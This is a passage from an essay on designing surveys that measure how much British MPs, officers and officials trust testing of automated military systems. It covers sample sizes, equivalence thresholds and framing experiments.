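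The third question has a correct answer, about 10%. Someone who answers 80% greatly overestimates what a year of testing can find, and probably trusts a clean test result too much. This question may be the most useful of the five because researchers can score it without access to secret test reports.

Every survey question should allow "don't know", and researchers should report how many people choose it. Chilton would presumably have chosen it in 2023. A survey that required a percentage might have recorded his lack of information as moderate confidence.

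Researchers could check whether trust in testing explains the MPs' answers about accidents by repeating the Estonia experiment with different descriptions of the testing. Some participants would read that Russia had switched the system on without testing it, and others that independent engineers had tested it for years. If Schwartz and Horowitz's suggestion is right, MPs who read that there had been no tests should become much more worried about automation, and members of the public who read about extensive testing should become less worried. If neither group changed its answers, some other explanation would be more likely.

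Researchers would struggle to recruit enough MPs for a survey that showed each one only one version of the description. If the standard deviation were 25 points, reliably detecting a six-point difference between two groups would take about 270 people in each, or 540 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons. Lushenko's method would require fewer because each person judges several descriptions. Those descriptions varied the platform on which the technology operated, which made no clear difference to the American officers' trust. Researchers could instead vary how much testing the technology had undergone.

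They should also decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as no difference. If they chose three points, for example, the whole range of plausible values would have to lie within three points of zero. The 2024 survey of MPs could not have met that standard because its range extended to at least 3.5 points.

The people who know most about the tests are the hardest to survey, because secrecy rules prevent them from discussing the results. A government could run an anonymous survey inside its own classified network and publish only the totals. It should ask the engineers who tested a system and the officials who approved it the same questions. If the officials were much more confident than the engineers, the government would have a good reason to delay fielding the system until it knew why.
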